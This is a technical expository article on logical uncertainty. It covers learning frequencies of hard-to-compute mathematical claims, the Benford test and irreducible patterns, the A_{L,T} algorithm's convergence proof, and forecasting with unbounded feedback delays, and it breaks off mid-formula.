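# Learning frequencies of hard-to-compute values without simulating each instance

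## Why a frequency can be cheaper to learn than a single answer

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from mathematics alone. It arises when someone has not done, or cannot do, the computation that would settle the statement. The usual example is a distant digit of π, such as the one at position 10^100. That digit has one definite value, but nobody can find it, because the known methods take a number of steps that grows at least about as fast as the position, and 10^100 steps is far beyond all the computers on Earth combined.

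Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a particular remote digit of π is a 7. Most people would price it at about ten cents. That is a sensible price even though, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the digits aren't random and mathematicians have not proved that π is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit turns up a tenth of the time. Someone who trades thousands of such tickets for different remote positions, without being able to tell which digits are 7s, will roughly break even at ten cents, gain by buying at eight and lose by buying at twelve. This holds as long as 7s keep making up about a tenth of the digits, as they do among the trillions computed so far.

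Uncertainty about a hard-to-compute value differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thought will help with that. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the observer can work out the output by thought alone, given enough time.

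Standard probability theory does not allow the ten-cent price. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability make whatever a statement implies at least as probable as the statement itself, so the only permitted price is a full dollar (or nothing, if the digit is not a 7). Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, who proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who must compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking suggested in the same year that probabilities need respect an implication only once the person has established it. This removes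 the contradiction but leaves open what the probabilities should be until then. The usual betting argument for the probability laws doesn't settle this either. It rules out any prices that expose a bettor to a sure loss, but, as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the bettor lacks can inflict such a loss. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic under limited deductive capacity, and MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, used probability theory and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven statements. Frequencies offer one way to fill the gap that Hacking left. Until a proof arrives, a reasoner can give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims turn out to be true.

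### Terms

A sentence is decidable relative to a background theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), if the theory either proves or refutes it, however long the proof. "The digit at position 10^100 is a 7" is decidable because a written record of the whole computation would be a proof or a refutation. Per-instance simulation means answering a single question by running the entire computation that determines its answer.

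An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on input n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n has 31 digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a sequence as efficiently computable if some program produces its nth member in time polynomial in n. For a sequence of sentences, this limits the time needed to write each sentence down, but not the time needed to determine whether it is true. "The digit at position 10^n is a 7" takes roughly n symbols to write and, by any known method, at least about 10^n steps to check. A laptop can find the 87,653rd digit in well under a second, so a position that looks large doesn't by itself make a digit hard to compute.

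Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the claims to which a calibrated predictor gives about 80%, about 80% are true. Bias is the average gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, over a chosen subsequence of the claims. A predictor can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it gives 30% to half of its claims, of which 80% are true, and 70% to the other half, of which 20% are true. Its average stated probability is 50%, and half the claims are true, so it has zero bias over the whole sequence but terrible calibration. If the claims instead alternate between true and false and the predictor always says 50%, it is perfectly calibrated. But the even-numbered claims are either all true or all false, so its bias over them is 0.5, the largest possible for a constant forecast of 50%. Whether a predictor passes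 the bias test therefore depends heavily on which subsequences the test allows.

Feedback delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. Someone forecasting tomorrow's rain waits a day. For mathematical claims, Garrabrant and colleagues model the arrival of answers as a deductive process, which is a list of proved sentences that is finite on every day and only grows. The delay for a claim is the number of days until the claim or its negation joins the list, which can be very large.

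### What the frequency costs

Suppose yes-or-no questions are numbered from 1 upwards, and question k takes 2^k steps to answer. On day n, a predictor must state a probability for question n using at most n² steps.

On day 2^20 (day 1,048,576), the budget is 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, which is enough to answer any question up to about k = 40. Question k came within the budget on day 2^(k/2), so the predictor has already stored the answers to earlier questions and now has about forty. If roughly half of them are "yes", it estimates a frequency near one half. The standard error of a frequency p estimated from m answers is √(p(1 − p)/m), here √(0.25/40), or about 0.08. The predictor can therefore assign question 1,048,576 a 50% chance of being a "yes", give or take eight percentage points.

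Simulating the question for day 2^20 would take 2^(1,048,576) steps, a number with 315,653 decimal digits. A budget of n² steps on day n would first cover that many steps on day 2^(524,288). Saving unspent steps hardly helps, because the daily budgets through day 2^20 total a little over 2^58 steps, enough to settle the first 57 questions and reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

Estimating the frequency takes little computation because the estimate contains so little information. It doesn't indicate whether the answer to question 1,048,576 is "yes", and a predictor that always gives 50% can get an individual case right only by luck. But the estimate is enough to set a fair price for a bet on a question of this kind.

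The predictor still learns the frequency slowly, because by day n it has answered only about 2 log₂ n questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, which means waiting from day 2^20 until day 2^80. A standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 answers, which the predictor will have on day 2^1250. Learning would be much faster if the number of steps per question grew more slowly. If question k took k³ steps, the budget of day 2^20 would be enough to answer about the first 1,400 questions, giving a standard error of about 0.013, while that day's own question would still take a million times the budget. The speed of learning a frequency depends on how many instances can be solved in few steps, regardless of how many steps the hardest ones take.

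### When early answers mislead

The formula for the standard error treats the forty settled answers and the answer to question 1,048,576 as random draws from the same source, which the set-up doesn't guarantee. For example, half of the answers could be "yes" up to question 999 and none from question 1,000 on. A predictor with n² steps on day n wouldn't settle question 1,000 until day 2^500. Until then, it would keep predicting 50% for questions whose answer is always "no", with a small and misleading standard error.

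Number theory has a well-known example of such a break. The logarithmic integral, a smooth function that approximates the number of primes below x, is too high at every x anyone has checked beyond the first few. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often, and a reversal occurs somewhere below about 1.4 × 10^316. Someone who learned from the checkable cases would have put the frequency of reversals at zero. So the settled instances have to resemble the unsettled ones, and one must either assume this as a premise of a theorem or prove it for the particular family.

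The other assumption is that no quick test separates the likelier instances from the rest. Prime numbers show what happens when such a test exists. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime, "before we've done any divisibility tests". For numbers near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. But no number of that size ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 is prime, and about 1 in 92 of those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is. A predictor that assigns 1 in 230 to every number has no bias over the whole sequence, but its probability is too low by a factor of 2.5 over the numbers ending in 7, so a gambler who checks last digits can win money from it indefinitely.

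Testing whether N is divisible by 3, then 7, then 11 refines the odds further. For primes, some algorithms settle the question in time polynomial in the number of digits of N, and a predictor with time to run one doesn't need a frequency. The interesting families are those in which the fast tests run out before the answer is known. A frequency is then the best the predictor can do, but it is hard to define exactly when the fast tests have run out. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a good reasoner's probabilities should match the rate at which similar claims are true, and remark that this is hard to state formally. The main difficulty is defining "similar".

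### Randomness relative to a set of rules

A workable definition comes from Richard von Mises's attempt to define random sequences. In 1919 he based probability theory on infinite sequences that he called Kollektivs. According to van Lambalgen's *Roots of Randomness*, a sequence is a Kollektiv if the relative frequency of each outcome approaches a limit, and that limit is the same in every subsequence picked out by an admissible place selection. A place selection is a procedure for choosing terms, and it is admissible if the choice of a term does not depend on that term's own value. Taking every third term is admissible, and so is taking each term that follows two 1s in a row. The second condition implies that no system for choosing when to bet improves a gambler's odds.

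Von Mises meant this as an account of what probability is. His *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* limits the theory to describing mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance, so a single digit of π would have no probability at all. Philosophers still disagree about which account of objective chance is right, if any is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*. Place selection is useful regardless, because we can apply it to any sequence of yes-or-no answers, including answers that mathematics fixes in advance.

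Its weak point was the word "admissible". Any sequence with infinitely many 1s has a subsequence consisting only of 1s, so if every subsequence counts as a possible selection, no Kollektivs exist, trivial cases aside. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church proposed admitting only the selections that an algorithm can carry out, which makes randomness relative to a set of rules. The algorithm uses the terms so far to determine whether to select the next one. A sequence of 0s and 1s is random in Church's sense if the frequency of 1s approaches a limit p and approaches the same p in every infinite subsequence that such an algorithm selects.

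Church's definition of randomness admits some sequences that a fair coin would almost never produce. Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that for any countable list of selection rules, some sequence passes all of them with frequency one half but has at least as many 1s as 0s at every point. Per Martin-Löf's stricter definition of 1966 excludes such sequences. Someone who only wants to learn a frequency can accept them, because the limit is still correct on every subsequence that a rule in the list selects.

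Church's set of rules is much too permissive for the digits of π. An algorithm can ignore the earlier digits, compute the next one from scratch, and select it exactly when it is a 7, so every selected digit is a 7. Church's definition allows this because the algorithm never reads the next digit from the sequence. The same method works on every sequence that a program can generate, including normal ones. For example, the sequence formed by writing the whole numbers one after another in binary is normal in base 2 but easy to predict.

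The remedy is to limit the running time of the rules as well. Suppose a rule may spend only polynomially many steps on its nth decision, and the nth claim is that the digit of π at position 10^n is a 7. No known method can compute that digit within the limit. A sequence of claims is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a class of selection rules, if the fraction of true claims approaches p along every infinite subsequence that a rule in the class selects. The primes fail this test because "take the numbers ending in 7" is a very fast rule. It is unknown whether the digits of π pass it with p = 1/10, and a proof is probably a long way off, since even the normality of π is unproven. Results about π are therefore conditional. If its digits pass the test, then the predictor's probability for a 7 approaches 10%.

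A sensible class of rules is close to what the predictor itself can compute. With very few rules, many sequences qualify as pseudorandom, including some with patterns that the predictor could have found and used, and for those a bare frequency is a poor forecast. If the rules may run much longer than the predictor, hardly any sequence of computable answers qualifies, so a theorem about pseudorandom sequences covers few cases. The rules are limited in this way in the Benford test, where the predictor estimates the frequency of a leading digit among numbers too large to write out, and in the theorems on logical inductors, whose probabilities are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

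## The first digits of 3↑ⁿ3: the Benford test

The Benford test evaluates programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences within a time limit. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program assigns a probability to the claim that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. It passes if this probability approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed the test as a baseline for any method of quickly assigning probabilities. The paper also gave an algorithm that passes, assuming the digits have no pattern a fast program could use.

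The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑¹k is 3^k. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑²k is a tower of k threes, each the exponent of the one below. In general, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)). The sequence starts with 3↑¹3 = 27 and 3↑²3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next term, 3↑³3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

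The first two terms begin with 2 and 7. Nobody knows the first digit of 3↑³3, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone ever will. The first digits of 3^m depend on the fractional part of m × log₁₀ 3. For a tower of four threes, m is 7,625,597,484,987 and the product is about 3,638,334,640,024.0997. Since 10^0.0997 is about 1.258, the number begins with 1258 and has about 3.6 trillion digits. This calculation requires log₁₀ 3 to slightly more decimal places than m has digits, which is about 15 places for four threes and 3.6 trillion for five. For six threes, the number of places is itself a number with 3.6 trillion digits. No computer could store that many digits of log₁₀ 3, and 3↑³3 would require far more.

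Other questions about these numbers are easy. The last digits of a tower of threes stop changing once the tower is high enough, so 3↑³3 and every later term end in 2464195387. In base 3 every term begins with a 1, because it is a power of 3. Mathematicians can also compute the final digits of Graham's number, a much larger power of 3, but its leading digit in base 10 is still an open problem, according to *Graham's number stable digits* (2024).

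### Why 30% is a conjecture

Benford's law gives the frequency of the leading digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. Cai, Hildebrand and Li (2018), in *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences*, trace it to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed it in tables of logarithms in 1881. The physicist Frank Benford later tabulated twenty data sets, from the areas of rivers to street addresses, and most fitted well.

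Benford's law is a theorem for the powers of 3. Berger and Hill derive it in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) from a result of Hermann Weyl: if a is irrational, the fractional parts of a, 2a, 3a and so on are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number log₁₀ 3 is irrational, since otherwise some power of 3, which is odd, would equal a power of 10, which is even. The power 3^m begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of m·log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2. By Weyl's theorem, this happens for a proportion log₁₀ 2 of all exponents m.

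Weyl's theorem doesn't establish that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law, even though every 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3. The theorem is about all the exponents in order, whereas this sequence uses only 3, 27, a tower of over seven trillion threes, and then still sparser ones. A sparse choice of exponents can produce any frequency. For example, 3^9 = 19,683, 3^11 = 177,147 and 3^13 = 1,594,323 all begin with 1, and there are infinitely many such exponents to choose from.

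Mathematicians can say little about the first digits of even some sequences that grow far more slowly than 3↑ⁿ3. Berger and Hill describe sequences that repeatedly apply the same non-linear polynomial. These follow Benford's law from almost every starting point, but there are infinitely many exceptions. For example, repeated squaring from 10 gives 100, 10,000 and other numbers that all begin with 1. For the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, in which each term is the square of the last plus 1, Berger and Hill write that there is "no theory at all" to decide whether it follows the law. According to Cai and colleagues, the question is also open for 2^(2^n). Nor can anyone check 3↑ⁿ3 by experiment, because only two of its first digits are known, and neither is 1.

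In the conference version of the paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 follows Benford's law. They think it probably does, and add that any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows the law would also work.

The test also rests on the assumption that no fast rule can pick out the 1s, which a correct overall frequency doesn't guarantee. Cai and colleagues list the leading digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 2^50. The block 2481361251 appears four times in a row, followed by 2481371251. Fifteen of the fifty digits are 1s, almost exactly as Benford's law predicts, yet every tenth power starting from 2^4 = 16 begins with a 1. This pattern eventually drifts because 2^10 is 1,024, not 1,000. But a fast rule that multiplies n by log₁₀ 2 still selects exactly the powers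 that begin with 1, so the leading digits of the powers of 2 are not pseudorandom even though they obey Benford's law.

An earlier version of the test, in the series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, had an exception of this kind. It used the Ackermann numbers, whose nth member is n↑ⁿn. If n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit is 1. A later post in the series explains that replacing n↑ⁿn with 3↑ⁿ3 removed the exception, so that the same probability is reasonable for every claim in the sequence.

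### Irreducible patterns

A program can pass the Benford test by always printing 0.30103. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalized test, in which the program must find the right frequency for every sequence of claims that looks like tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a list of all sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T(N) be a time limit that increases with N. Take an infinite set S of positions in the list such that ZFC proves or refutes every sentence in S, and some program can tell within T(N) steps whether N belongs to S. Now let W be any other program, k(W) its length in bits, and r(m, W) the fraction of provable sentences among the first m members of S that W accepts within the time limit. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such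 that

|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for every program W and every m from 3 upwards for which W accepts at least m members of S.

The time limit T may be anything from N to 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. Even the largest limit is eventually too low to compute 3↑ⁿ3, because k stays fixed as n grows, so the assumption that fast rules can't find the 1s remains plausible for every permitted T.

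The factor √(log log m)/√m comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a run of coin tosses strays from its average. The standard error, proportional to 1/√m, applies to one fixed number of tosses. But the definition must hold at every m, and a fair coin tossed forever will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of its standard error. According to the law, the deviation reaches the order of √(log log m)/√m infinitely often but exceeds a large enough multiple of it only finitely often, so a fair coin would fail any bound that shrank faster. The extra factor √(log log m) is small, about 1.6 when m is a million and 2.3 when m is 10^100.

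The factor k(W) allows for coincidence. For any finite stretch of S, some program accepts only the true sentences because it contains a list of them. Such a list takes at least on the order of m bits for m sentences, so the bound for that program is greater than 1 and excludes nothing. If a short program selects a subsequence with a different frequency, the difference reflects a real pattern.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be irreducible with probability 1. The proof needs a single constant c that works for infinitely many programs. They show that the probability of a given program of between 2^ℓ and 2^(ℓ+1) bits ever breaking the bound is at most ε^(2^ℓ), where a larger c makes ε smaller. There are at most 4^(2^ℓ) such programs, so the probability that at least one program of any length breaks the bound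 is at most the sum of (4ε)^(2^ℓ) over all ℓ, which goes to zero as ε does.

This definition is stricter than a time-limited version of Church's because it specifies how fast the frequency must converge as well as its limit. For example, if a coin's chance of heads on toss n is p + 1/log n, its frequency of heads approaches p on every subsequence that a rule can select in advance, but too slowly to satisfy the bound. Garrabrant and colleagues write that any reasonable definition inspired by algorithmic randomness would imply theirs, but this is true only of definitions that also control the speed of convergence.

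### The algorithm

One natural approach is to find short programs that answered the earlier questions correctly and use them to answer the next one. A post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes one such attempt, modelled on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that favours the shortest programs consistent with the data. The attempt probably fails the Benford test because it selects programs for getting all their answers right together.

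The post's example adds claims that one Benford claim and a much later one are either both true or both false. If the digits behave like independent tosses, such a link holds with probability 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. A program must guess at the link before it can compute either digit. By the time it reaches the later Benford claim, it can compute the earlier digit, and it must follow its old guess about the link to keep its answers consistent. When the earlier digit is a 1, it will therefore answer "yes" about 58% of the time instead of 30%. Either the Benford claims or the links end up with the wrong probability. This argument is not a proof, and the original example needed repair in the discussion below the post.

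The algorithm A_{L,T} avoids the problem by judging a probability separately on each subsequence. To assign a probability to sentence N, it considers every candidate P among 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and every pair of programs X and Y that have at most log N bits and accept N within T(N) steps. X represents a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose frequency might apply to sentence N. Y represents a challenge, a narrower or different set that also contains N and might have another frequency. The algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs accept and runs a proof search L on each for up to T(N) steps. Let Q be the number of sentences settled before the search first fails, F the fraction of those that are true, and K(X) and K(Y) the lengths of the programs in bits. The score is

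B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

A lower score is better. The second term is large when P is far from the observed frequency and there is a lot of evidence. Dividing by K(Y) gives less weight to long challenges, where differences can appear by coincidence, and K(X) penalizes ad hoc reference classes. Suppose X has 20 bits, Y has 10 and the observed frequency is 0.30. With 10,000 settled sentences, the second term is zero for P = 0.30 and 1.3 for P = 0.50, so both candidates score 20. With 10 million settled sentences, P = 0.50 scores 38 and P = 0.30 still scores 20.

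The algorithm outputs the P that minimizes the maximum over Y of the minimum over X of B_N(X, Y, P). P is a good answer if, for every challenge Y, there is a short reference class X such that the sentences in both X and Y have a frequency close to P.

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias. Suppose the true sentences in a pattern have short proofs and the false ones have long refutations. If the algorithm counted every answer it could find in time, nearly all of them would be "true". Because it stops at the first sentence it can't settle, it counts every sentence before that point, whether the answer came quickly or slowly.

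The running time is O(T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N)). There are N + 1 candidates for P, at most about N programs of the permitted length for each of X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences to check, which gives the factor N⁴. Simulating a program for T(N) steps on a universal machine takes on the order of T(N) · log T(N) steps. The predictor therefore takes somewhat more time than the selection rules, which are limited to T(N). Garrabrant (2015) gives the same algorithm in readable pseudocode in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* and notes that he did not try to make it efficient.

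### Why the probabilities converge

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be a program that recognizes its members. The proof shows that some candidate close to p always scores below a fixed constant, and that every candidate far from p eventually scores at least that constant.

Lemma 5.1 covers the candidate close to p. This candidate is p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N, and the reference class X is Z itself. For any challenge Y, the sentences in both Y and Z are a quickly computable selection from S, so by the definition of an irreducible pattern their frequency is within c · K(Y) · √(log log Q)/√Q of p. Rounding adds at most 1/N, which is small enough to absorb. Dividing by the factors in the score leaves a second term below C = K(Z) + c. The first term, K(Z), is also below C, so the score is below C for every Y. The preprint, the conference version and the post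 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* all print this step as B_N > C, but the inequalities before it and the conclusion after it require B_N < C.

In Lemma 5.2, Z is the challenge. Suppose P differs from p by at least ε. Any reference class X of C bits or more scores at least C because of its length, which leaves only finitely many shorter programs to check. Each of them selects a subsequence of S when combined with Z, and on that subsequence the frequency approaches p. The gap between F and P therefore stays close to ε or above, while √Q/√(log log Q) grows without limit, so the score eventually reaches C. A program that shares only finitely many sentences with S can't keep the score below C for long, because X has to accept sentence N.

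By Lemma 5.1, the lowest achievable score is below C. By Lemma 5.2, only candidates within ε of p score below C when N is large enough. The output is therefore within ε of p for all large enough N in S, and since ε was arbitrary, it converges to p. Hence A_{L,T} passes the generalized Benford test (Theorem 5.3). It also passes the original test if the claims about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀ 2.

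### How much evidence the theorem needs

The second lemma works only if Q, the number of settled sentences, grows without limit. It does, because ZFC proves or refutes every sentence in S and the time limit keeps rising. But the lemma gives no date by which Q will be large enough, and the condition in its proof is demanding. Q must satisfy

ε · √Q / (K(Z) · √(log log Q)) ≥ C + c.

Suppose Z has 100 bits, a small size for a program that recognizes sentences about up-arrows, and c = 1. To guarantee a probability within 0.01 of the true frequency, Q must then be about 3.5 trillion. In any run that a physical computer could complete, the Benford sequence contains only two settled sentences, both false. Settling the third requires the first digit of 3↑³3. Since T(N) is at most 3↑ᵏN for a fixed k, settling the claims for n well above k requires N itself to be a number of this kind, with nearly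 as many arrows.

A person who answers 30% for 3↑³3 is comparing it with ordinary powers of 3, billions of which are easy to check. A_{L,T} can consider a reference class that contains both, but the claim about 3↑³3 is a short sentence, so it comes early in any list ordered by length. For later questions, the count for any class that includes this claim stops there, unless the class's program explicitly excludes it, which makes the program longer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will learn from the easier numbers. If there is too little evidence to separate the candidates, their scores tie, and the pseudocode keeps the lowest tied value of P because it tries them in increasing order.

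Patterns whose instances take less computation supply evidence sooner, but the algorithm is still impossible to run at the sizes the proof requires. It considers only programs of at most log N bits, so a 100-bit Z is not included until N reaches 2^100, or about 10^30. The loop over candidates for P alone then has about 10^30 passes, and the bound N⁴ is about 10^120. A computer that made 10^18 passes per second would need some 40,000 years just to count through the candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm's running time is too long to be practical. They offer it as proof that a program can have the property at all, for patterns anywhere in mathematics that ZFC can express.

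### Undecidable sentences and coherence

The theorem also applies to a single sentence ψ, through the infinite sequence ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on, whose members all mean the same thing. If ZFC proves ψ, this sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's probabilities converge to 1. If ZFC refutes ψ, they converge to 0. But ZFC neither proves nor refutes some sentences, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. For such a sentence, the proof search never proves or refutes even the first member of the sequence, and it is unclear whether the probabilities converge.

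Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether some program passes the generalized Benford test and also converges, along the double negations, for every sentence. They also ask whether such a program's limits can be coherent, meaning that provable sentences get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probability of φ always equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". Earlier methods achieved coherence in the limit of unlimited computing time but gave no guarantee about frequencies with finite computing time. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, converge to coherent limits and learn frequencies, for a related definition of pseudorandomness.

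The obstacle for A_{L,T} seems to be the rule that stops its count at the first unsettled sentence. *Benford Test with Gaps* reports that every method its author then knew for passing the test relied on this rule, which appeared to interfere with coherence. The post proposes a harder test that mixes in undecidable sentences at a fixed rate. If a third of the sentences are provable, a third refutable and a third undecidable, with no quick way to tell them apart, the probabilities should end up between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on how many of the undecidable sentences one counts as true.

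No program can always meet a requirement that its probabilities converge to exactly 1/2, the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences. To show this, the post modifies the nth undecidable sentence so that it is also true if the program outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times. If the program goes below 3/5 only finitely often, nearly all of these sentences stay undecidable, so its probabilities must converge to 1/2. But then they fall below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. If the program goes below 3/5 infinitely often, every undecidable sentence becomes true, which makes two thirds of all the sentences true. The program must then converge to 2/3, which it can't do while it keeps returning below 3/5.

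## Answers that arrive ever later: forecasting with unbounded delays

The algorithm A_{L,T} learns only from the answers that come before the first gap in its record. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) instead treats the prediction of resource-intensive computations as online learning, in which a program predicts outcomes one after another and improves as it finds out how its earlier predictions turned out. When the outcomes are results of ever larger computations, the feedback delay grows without limit. For example, a program might watch many small runs of a physics simulator, learn to predict medium-sized runs, and then predict runs too large for any computer to finish.

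### The model

The environment is a probability distribution over an infinite sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, together with an infinite sequence of observations. Each observation is a finite list that reveals some of the outcomes. Outcomes can appear in any order, and some may never appear.

A forecaster is a program that reads the observations so far and predicts the next outcome. It may abstain, so one forecaster can specialize in digits of π and another in whether Turing machines halt. The learner has a possibly infinite list F of forecasters, at least one of which always makes a prediction.

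Real computations aren't random, but Garrabrant and colleagues use random outcomes so that each prediction has a correct value, which is the probability of the outcome given the observations.

A loss function measures how bad a prediction was. With squared error, a forecaster that gives heads probability p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is lowest at p = q, and any other p adds (p − q)² to it. The theory allows any loss that is Lipschitz (a change in the prediction changes the loss by at most a proportional amount) and strongly convex (its graph curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola).

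A forecaster's regret after n predictions is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any forecaster in F. A forecaster is consistent if its expected regret divided by n goes to zero. When feedback is immediate, standard methods are consistent, and their regret typically grows like √n.

### One coin, many outcomes

No forecaster is consistent in every environment with unbounded delays. The proof uses a sequence of fair coins. The first coin determines one outcome, the second the next ten, and coin k the next 10^(k−1). The forecasters must make all their predictions for a coin before they learn how it landed.

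The best prediction is always 50%, which costs 0.25 each time. Suppose F also contains two gamblers, one that is always certain of heads and one that is always certain of tails. If the first four coins land tails, heads, tails, heads, the total losses are:

| Coin | Lands | Predictions so far | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails | Average regret of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
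| 2 | heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 | 1,010 | 0.16 |

After every coin, one of the gamblers has a lower total loss than the 50% forecaster, even though each gambler's expected loss is twice as high. The latest coin determines more than nine tenths of all the outcomes so far, so the gambler who called it correctly has been wrong on less than a tenth of them. The 50% forecaster has lost 0.25 on every outcome, so its average regret at the end of a run is always above 0.15.

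Other forecasters have the same problem. A forecaster that knows nothing about a fair coin has an expected loss of at least 0.25 per prediction, whatever it predicts, while the luckier gambler has lost less than 0.1 per prediction, so every forecaster's expected average regret is above 0.15 at the end of every run. Garrabrant and colleagues also claim a gap of at least 15% in each individual case where a forecaster favors the wrong outcome for the latest coin. The gap can be as small as 12.5% if the forecaster guessed all the earlier coins correctly, but this doesn't affect the result.

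In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned to assess work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a reviewer doubted the example, believing that the 50% forecaster's regret vanishes in expectation. That is true if the rival is chosen before the coins land, because each gambler's expected loss is then 0.5 per prediction. But regret here is measured against the rival that turns out best, and one of the two gamblers always does better than the forecaster.

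The impossibility example needs outcomes that depend on one another and that all remain hidden until the predictions have been made. Another reviewer called the impossibility trivial, since a learner whose feedback on outcome n takes exp(n) steps has seen only about log T outcomes by step T. But long delays alone do not cause the failure. If every outcome came from a new coin, the 50% forecaster would almost certainly do far better than both gamblers, however late the answers arrived. Long runs of outcomes from the same coin are not enough either, because with prompt feedback a forecaster would know each coin after one prediction.

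Simpler methods also fail on such a sequence. After each run, at least 90% or at most 10% of all the revealed outcomes are heads, and a predictor that counts them would use that figure for the next fair coin. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use the exponentially weighted average, a standard method in which each forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially with its total loss. In this example, one gambler always leads by more than 0.15n at the end of a run. With the usual learning rates, which shrink like 1/√n, nearly all the weight is on that gambler when the method has to predict the next coin.

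One possible remedy is to give later losses less weight. If the loss on prediction n has a weight proportional to 1/n, every run has about the same total weight, and a gambler's luck averages out. But if coin k determines 10^(10^k) outcomes instead, each run again has about ten times the weight of the one before. A different weighting would fix that sequence too, but choosing it would require knowing the structure of the environment in advance.

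Similar dependence can occur in real computations. A chaotic subsystem might appear in many large runs of a physics simulator, so that one unpredictable fact determines many results. (Logical inductors run into the same difficulty with a sequence of correlated clusters, where patient weightings play a part.)

### Scoring on independent subsequences

Garrabrant and colleagues compare forecasters only on independent subsequences of their predictions, meaning those in which each prediction's outcome is known by the time of the next one. In the coin example, an independent subsequence contains at most one prediction per coin, so a gambler can no longer win ten thousand times with one lucky guess. After 20 coins, the gambler who always says heads leads the 50% forecaster only if four or fewer landed tails, which has a probability of about 0.6%. However, the comparison uses only 20 of the roughly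 10^19 outcomes that those coins determine.

Their algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal predictor"), numbers the forecasters f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. To compare fᵢ with fⱼ, it goes through the predictions in order until it finds one where the two differ by more than 1/m, for some whole number m. It then ignores all further predictions until the outcome of that one arrives, adds the prediction to the test sequence, and looks for the next disagreement. (The pseudocode in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* adds the time when the outcome arrived, but the score needs the time of the prediction.)

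The relative score of fᵢ against fⱼ is the sum, over the test sequence, of

(loss of fᵢ) − (loss of fⱼ) − ρε/(2m²),

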